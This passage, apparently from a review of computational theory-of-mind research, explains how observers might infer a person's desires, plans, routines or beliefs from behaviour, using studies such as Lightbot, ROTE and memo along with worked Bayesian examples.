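Neither desire matches the game. With And, a basket is worth nothing unless the box also breaks, and with Or, breaking the box is worth as much as making a basket. A desire for the basket alone comes closer, but it gives the player no reason to prefer a shot that also breaks the box.

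The size of the bonus affects behaviour, unlike the completion reward in the 2017 model, which cancels out. Suppose τ is 1 and a player can choose between a shot that reaches the basket and one that also breaks the box. She is about seven times as likely to choose the second shot as the first if the bonus is 2, and about 150 times as likely if it is 5. An observer could therefore learn something about how much she values breaking the box from how often she chooses the first shot. But the observer also has many more hypotheses to consider, because each structure can come with different points.

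Penalties modify a goal in a similar way. A player who loses points for hitting a portal still aims for the bin but prefers a path that avoids the portal. In a comparable example of combined goals from Abel and Ho, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually.

Extra conditions therefore work differently in the two models. Adding a subgoal to a desire with And leaves fewer ways to earn the reward. But in the ball-launching game, goals with more conditions tended to reward a slightly larger share of the possible shots (a correlation of 0.22) and to have a wider range of possible scores (0.50). Davidson and colleagues conclude that people often add conditions for bonuses and minor objectives.

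The scoring rules are flexible in this way, but the model ignores effort. Every attempt is a single shot, and a powerful shot is treated as no more effortful than a gentle one. The model infers goals from how accurately a player aims, whereas the 2017 model infers them partly from the route she takes. A model of everyday desires would need to include both flexible scoring and effort, since a man who wants coffee and would quite like a scone with it may skip the scone if the queue is long.

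It is less clear how common partial credit is outside games. Both experiments required participants to provide a scoring system, and the second used a form that asked them to assign points to different outcomes. Participants may have added many of the bonuses only because of that request. Some everyday goals seem to allow partial success. For example, buying four of the five things on a shopping list is better than buying none. An all-or-nothing reward better describes other goals, such as getting coffee with milk for someone who won't drink it without. Researchers could test this by asking people to describe goals they already have, without mentioning points, and then asking how satisfied they would be with each partial result.

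## Whether the structure lies in the desire, the plan, the routine or the world

Every day a woman goes to A and then to C. She may want to visit them in that order. She may want to visit both in any order, and start with A because it takes less effort. She may be following a routine that she no longer thinks about. Or the world may require the order, just as nobody can fire a water gun before filling it. An observer sees the same path in all four cases, but the order is part of what she wants only in the first.

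### What a detour reveals

The cost of the route can count against one of these explanations. Suppose that going to A and then C costs 8, going to C and then A costs 6, and τ is 1. As an earlier example showed, someone who wants "A and C" would take the route that costs 2 units more only about 12 per cent of the time, whereas someone who wants "A then C" would always take it. Seeing the person go to A and then C on one day therefore favours the ordered desire by about 8 to 1, and seeing it on two days favours it by about 70 to 1. If both orders cost the same, one day would favour it by only 2 to 1. If the observed order were cheaper by 2 units, the ratio would be only 1.14 to 1.

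The detour doesn't rule out a routine or a constraint in the world. A woman who does the same thing every morning goes to A first with probability close to 1, and so does a woman who can't use C until she has been to A. Both explanations predict the path as well as the ordered desire does, so the observer can distinguish the three only by their prior probabilities.

A simplicity prior may even favour the constraint. If C is useless without A, she may want only C, and a planner will send her to A first as long as its state records whether she has been there. The expression "C" has length 1 and "A then C" has length 3, so with λ at 2 the shorter desire has a prior about 55 times higher. An observer who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that C requires A should still favour "she wants C, and C requires A" by more than 5 to 1. The 2017 model does not make this comparison because it uses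 the same expressions for desires and, in the factory experiment, for required procedures.

### Plans that are easy to describe

The detour calculation accounts only for movement, but people also have to think of a plan and remember it. *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) studied what makes people prefer one plan to another. Plans are normally hidden, so participants wrote theirs as programs.

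Participants played Lightbot, a game in which a robot on a grid has to switch on every blue square. They gave the robot instructions to walk, jump, turn left, turn right or switch on a light. They could also put a series of instructions into a subroutine and call it with one instruction. The researchers analysed programs from 171 people with little or no programming training, who each had ten tasks. The shortest program for a task earned a bonus of $0.40, and longer ones earned less.

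In two tasks, more people wrote a robot program that used one subroutine more often than an alternative with fewer steps or instructions. In the first task, 59 people wrote a program that used the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" three times. It had 13 instructions and took 18 steps. Only one person wrote a program that took 15 steps with the same number of instructions. In the second task, 19 people wrote a program with 16 instructions, while three wrote one with 15 that produced exactly the same steps.

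Correa and colleagues explain these choices with a grammar that changes as a person uses it. When the program calls a subroutine, the probability of choosing an existing one is proportional to the number of earlier calls to it, and that of creating a new one is proportional to a constant, α. If α is 1, a program that has called only one subroutine, twice, will call it again with probability 2/3 and create a new one with probability 1/3. This favors reuse beyond the length it saves, because two programs of equal length can differ in how often they reuse a part.

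The researchers compared this account with simpler ones using a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| What the model assumes people prefer | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 43,419 |
| Fewer instructions | 33,582 |
| Fewer steps | 31,769 |
| Fewer instructions and fewer steps | 30,549 |
| Reuse of subroutines | 26,987 |
| Reuse of subroutines and fewer steps | 25,680 |

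One of the two models with reuse was the best in every task. People therefore cared about reuse for its own sake, as well as the robot's effort and the length of the description. Those who wrote the more common programs finished sooner and needed fewer test runs, which suggests these plans were easier to think through.

The goal in every task was only to have all the lights on, in any order. The repeated pattern of three steps and a light belonged entirely to the plan. An observer who assumed that people minimise steps could easily misread the pattern. With τ at 1, three extra steps make a path about 20 times less probable than the shorter one, so the observer would look for a further desire to explain the longer path.

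The same could be true of the woman who goes to A first. If that order takes her 2 fewer units of thought, perhaps because it follows a street she knows, the two orders are equally good overall. Her path then favours the ordered desire by 2 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

The Lightbot results may exaggerate the effect, because the robot did the walking and participants earned nothing for saving steps. Correa and colleagues also warn that the interface's ready-made slots for subroutines may have encouraged reuse. The participants were making their own plans, so the experiment does not test whether observers expect other people to plan this way.

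### Routines without goals

A person at a crossing waits for the green light and then walks. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can predict this without working out where she is going or what she believes, because she is following a familiar script. The paper's method, ROTE, infers a program for her behaviour instead of a goal.

ROTE gives a language model a record of what someone has done and prompts it to write many short Python programs that could have produced the record. Each program specifies one action for every situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions, so a single mismatched action does not rule out a program. It then applies Bayes' rule with a prior that favours short programs, and predicts the next action by averaging over the most probable programs.

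Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. The predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has 0.02. A program that gets every step right is therefore 45 times as probable as a program of the same length that gets one step wrong. For the woman's daily path, the program "walk to A, then walk to C" is right every time. The calculation doesn't include the effort of the route, so her detour needs no explanation.

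The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid or moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and asked ten people to act out each one as they understood it. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE's predictions were about as accurate as those of the 25 observers.

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than AutoToM, which uses a language model to suggest goals and beliefs and then tests them by inverse planning. This comparison favours routines because the people being predicted were acting out scripts. AutoToM also depends on the language model to suggest the right goal, and the researchers used small models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. Its lower accuracy may therefore come from bad suggestions rather than from inverse planning itself.

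The differences between tasks are more informative. ROTE did better than people on repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People did much better on scripts with a goal, such as the one with the pink blocks, and also on the clockwise patrol of the grid. Observers may well use both kinds of explanation, choosing whichever suits the behaviour. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether ROTE's programs resemble the way people reason about minds.

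Routines and desires can also be hard to separate. Python can express any calculation, and some of the researchers' own scripts search for the shortest route to an object. A program that finds the shortest route to A and then the shortest route to C is almost the same as the desire "A then C" in Act combined with its planner. The two explanations differ clearly only when the routine is a fixed series of movements or continues after it has lost its purpose.

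### Rules of the world, and beliefs about them

Observers take the rules of the world into account. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, showed people animations of a player crossing a maze to reach one of four gems. The player had to collect keys to open the coloured doors that blocked the way. The researchers changed only the written rules. In the basic version, a key opened one door of its own colour. In other versions, a door needed two keys, a key opened every door of its colour, or a key opened a door of a different colour. About 20 people judged each version.

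In one animation, the player walks up a few squares and turns right, towards a blue key. Under the basic rules, people thought gem B was the most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone to the nearer blue keys on the left. When a key could open every door of its colour, they judged A and B almost equally likely, because that one key now opened the way to both. The change in judgment must come from the rules, because the movements were identical.

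The researchers compared these judgments with a model that represents rules and goals separately. A language model turns the written instructions into a formal description of what each action requires and changes, and an inverse planner then infers the goal. The model's correlation with people's judgments was between 0.74 and 0.79 across the four versions. The correlation between the judgments of two halves of the participants was between 0.73 and 0.80, so there was little left for the model to explain. For the basic and two-key versions, the uncertainty ranges for these two correlations overlapped almost completely.

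A person acts on the rule she believes, which may not be the real one. If the woman wrongly thinks she needs a ticket from A to enter C, she will go to A every day even though nothing requires it. To explain this, an observer has to attribute to her a structured belief of the form "if I have no ticket, I can't enter". Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggested that a grammar could generate beliefs as well as desires.

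Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, tested how people judge structured statements about belief. They used the same kind of maze but hid some of the keys in boxes. Only the player knew what was in each box. As 100 people watched, they chose the gems that the player might be after and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". Other statements used "not", "and" and "or", for example that a blue or red key was in either box 2 or box 3.

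For every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, the model uses a planner to compute how probable the player's moves would be. A language model translates a statement into a logical formula, and the statement's probability is the total probability of the arrangements in which the formula is true. For example, if the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, the arrangements with a blue key in box 1 become improbable, and people drew the same conclusion.

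Over 18 scenarios, the model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about belief. A simpler model, in which the player always moves physically closer to the gem, could not explain a player walking away from a gem to fetch a key. Its correlations were 0.17 and 0.04.

The correlation of 0.92 depends on an unusual prior, in which every statement starts with a probability of 0.5. When every arrangement started out equally probable instead, the correlation was 0.86. Under that prior, if a key could be in any of three boxes, "the key is in box 1" has a probability of one third before the player moves, and "the key is in box 1 or box 2" has a probability of two thirds. People's ratings did not reflect this difference. Ying and colleagues suggest that people attribute a belief only when they have some evidence for it. If people treat desires the same way,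 their ratings of "A or B" may depend more on the evidence in the path than on a prior over expressions.

These results support structured *statements* about belief more than a grammar that generates beliefs, because the researchers supplied the statements. The player's beliefs in this model are also always true, so it cannot represent the woman with the unnecessary ticket or somebody who isn't sure where she left her laptop.

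### Theory of mind as a programming language

A grammar of desires describes only one part of what an observer thinks about. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a person's whole theory of mind is a domain-specific programming language, meaning one designed for a single kind of task, as SQL is for searching databases. Their example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists already use to build models of social reasoning. Its basic words include "knows", "wants", "thinks", "chooses" and "observes".

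One line of memo describes how a man called Ali picks a bar:

`Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(quality(b) - distance(b)))`

The abbreviation "wpp" means "with probability proportional to", so this is softmax choice with τ = 1. If one bar has a utility of 3 and another 2, Ali goes to the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

A second person, Zoe, wants to meet him but doesn't know where he will go. The programmer places the line about Ali inside a "Zoe thinks" statement and has Zoe choose a bar according to her expected utility, where meeting Ali is worth 10. The better bar has an expected utility of 7.3 and the other 2.7, so she chooses the better one about 99 per cent of the time. They meet about 73 per cent of the time. The same words can describe Ali's view of Zoe's view of Ali, and so on to any depth.

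Chandra and colleagues locate the theory in which programs cannot be written in memo. If a programmer forgets to use an expectation and lets Zoe's choice depend directly on where Ali really is, Zoe would find him nearly every time, as if she could read his mind. A general probabilistic language runs this program and returns the wrong answer, while memo reports an error. On this view, a three-year-old who cannot yet represent false beliefs has a different language, in which some programs an adult could write are impossible.

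In a grammar of desires such as Act, an expression stands for something one person could want, and the planner and Bayes' rule are separate from it. A program in memo describes a whole situation, including who is involved, what each person knows and wants, and what they think about one another. The desire fills one slot in that program. In the examples, it is a utility such as quality minus distance, or a condition such as having reached a place with food. The proposal therefore does not settle whether desires have a grammar of their own. An expression such as "A then C" could fill the slot after "wants" if the programmer also supplied a record of where the person had been.

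Memo also keeps facts about the world separate from calculations about beliefs and choices. Chandra and colleagues point out that the original program for the food-truck model mixed those calculations with facts about walls and walking distances. In their version, ordinary Python code describes how a step changes the student's position, and memo uses the result but contains no information about walls. Other theories, such as an intuitive theory of physics, could also be languages and supply these facts.

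They illustrate the connection with an event from a classic infant study, although their claims are about adults. An agent jumps on its way to a target, and a screen hides what is beneath the jump. Observers infer that there is probably an obstacle. Suppose that jumping gives the agent 3 units less reward than walking and that the observer starts with a 20 per cent chance of an obstacle. With τ at 1, the agent would jump over empty ground only about 5 per cent of the time, but it has to jump if something is in the way. Seeing the jump therefore raises the probability of an obstacle to about 84 per cent. As with the detour to A, the observer has to explain an action that lowers the agent's reward, but here the observer infers an obstacle in the world instead of adding "jump" to what the agent wants.

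The paper is a theoretical proposal, developed through worked examples. Chandra and colleagues grant that a programmer could write any memo model in a general language such as Python, so a good fit between one memo model and people's judgments is no evidence that people think in a language like memo. Better evidence would be that people have trouble thinking about the situations memo rejects, or that children's mistakes match the programs a simpler language could express.

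### Observations that would separate the explanations

Watching the woman take the same path for another year would not show why she goes to A first. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, point out that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. To tell the possible explanations apart, something has to change and she has to know about it. The table gives the predictions for three such changes.

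| Why she goes to A, then C | Starting with C becomes much cheaper | C no longer requires A | She moves to a new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants that order | Still A first | Still A first | A first, by a short route |
| She wants both, and A first was cheaper | C first | No change | Whichever order is cheaper there |
| She follows a routine | Still A first, at least for a while | Still A first, at least for a while | Depends on what the routine specifies |
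| She wants C, and C required A | Still A first | Straight to C | A first only if the rule applies there |

Each change mainly tests one explanation. Making it less effort to visit C first tests whether she was saving effort, as in the detour calculation. Removing the rule tests whether she only ever wanted C. If going through A adds 4 units to the trip, a woman who wants only C will still go that way about 2 per cent of the time when τ is 1. A single visit to A after the change is therefore strong evidence that she has some other reason to go there.

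Testing whether a mistaken belief explains the order requires changing what she thinks. If somebody tells her that she never needed a ticket and she then goes straight to C, the order came from her belief. Doering and colleagues built a model that treats beliefs and desires separately. It predicts which of 24 places simulated pedestrians will visit when they wrongly think some are closed. Changing the inferred preference shifted the predictions to places that suited the new preference. Marking a place as closed in the pedestrian's belief made a visit there less likely, though this effect was less straightforward. The researchers knew each pedestrian's beliefs and desires because they had programmed them, which is never the case with real people.

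A desire and a routine of fixed movements predict different behavior in a new town. The routine "turn left and walk two blocks" may lead to a wall, while a planner with the desire "A then C" finds both places again. Jha and colleagues ran a similar test on scripted agents. After watching an agent for 20 steps, their method, ROTE, used the programs it had inferred to predict the agent's next ten actions in a different layout. Its accuracy fell but remained higher than the other methods' accuracy. Because the agents were scripted, the test shows that an inferred routine can transfer to a new layout, but not that people's routines do.

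The tests in the table can't distinguish an ordered desire from a routine that specifies "A, then C" but leaves the route between them open. Giving the woman what she gets at A before she leaves home could separate the two. Suppose she buys coffee at A, and a friend has already brought her one. If she wants coffee and then whatever C offers, she will go straight to C, but if she is following a routine, she will still go to A, at least for the first few mornings.

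In experiments that cover parts of this question, people adjust their judgments when a wall has a gap in it and when a key opens more doors, and in a 2009 experiment they predicted an agent's path from a new starting point. None of these experiments asked people to choose among all four explanations of one path: the desire, the plan, the routine and the world. Researchers could show participants the woman's detour, let them pick which change to see next, and then ask what she will do. A participant who always asks how much effort the route takes and never asks about the rules is probably not considering that the world might require the order.
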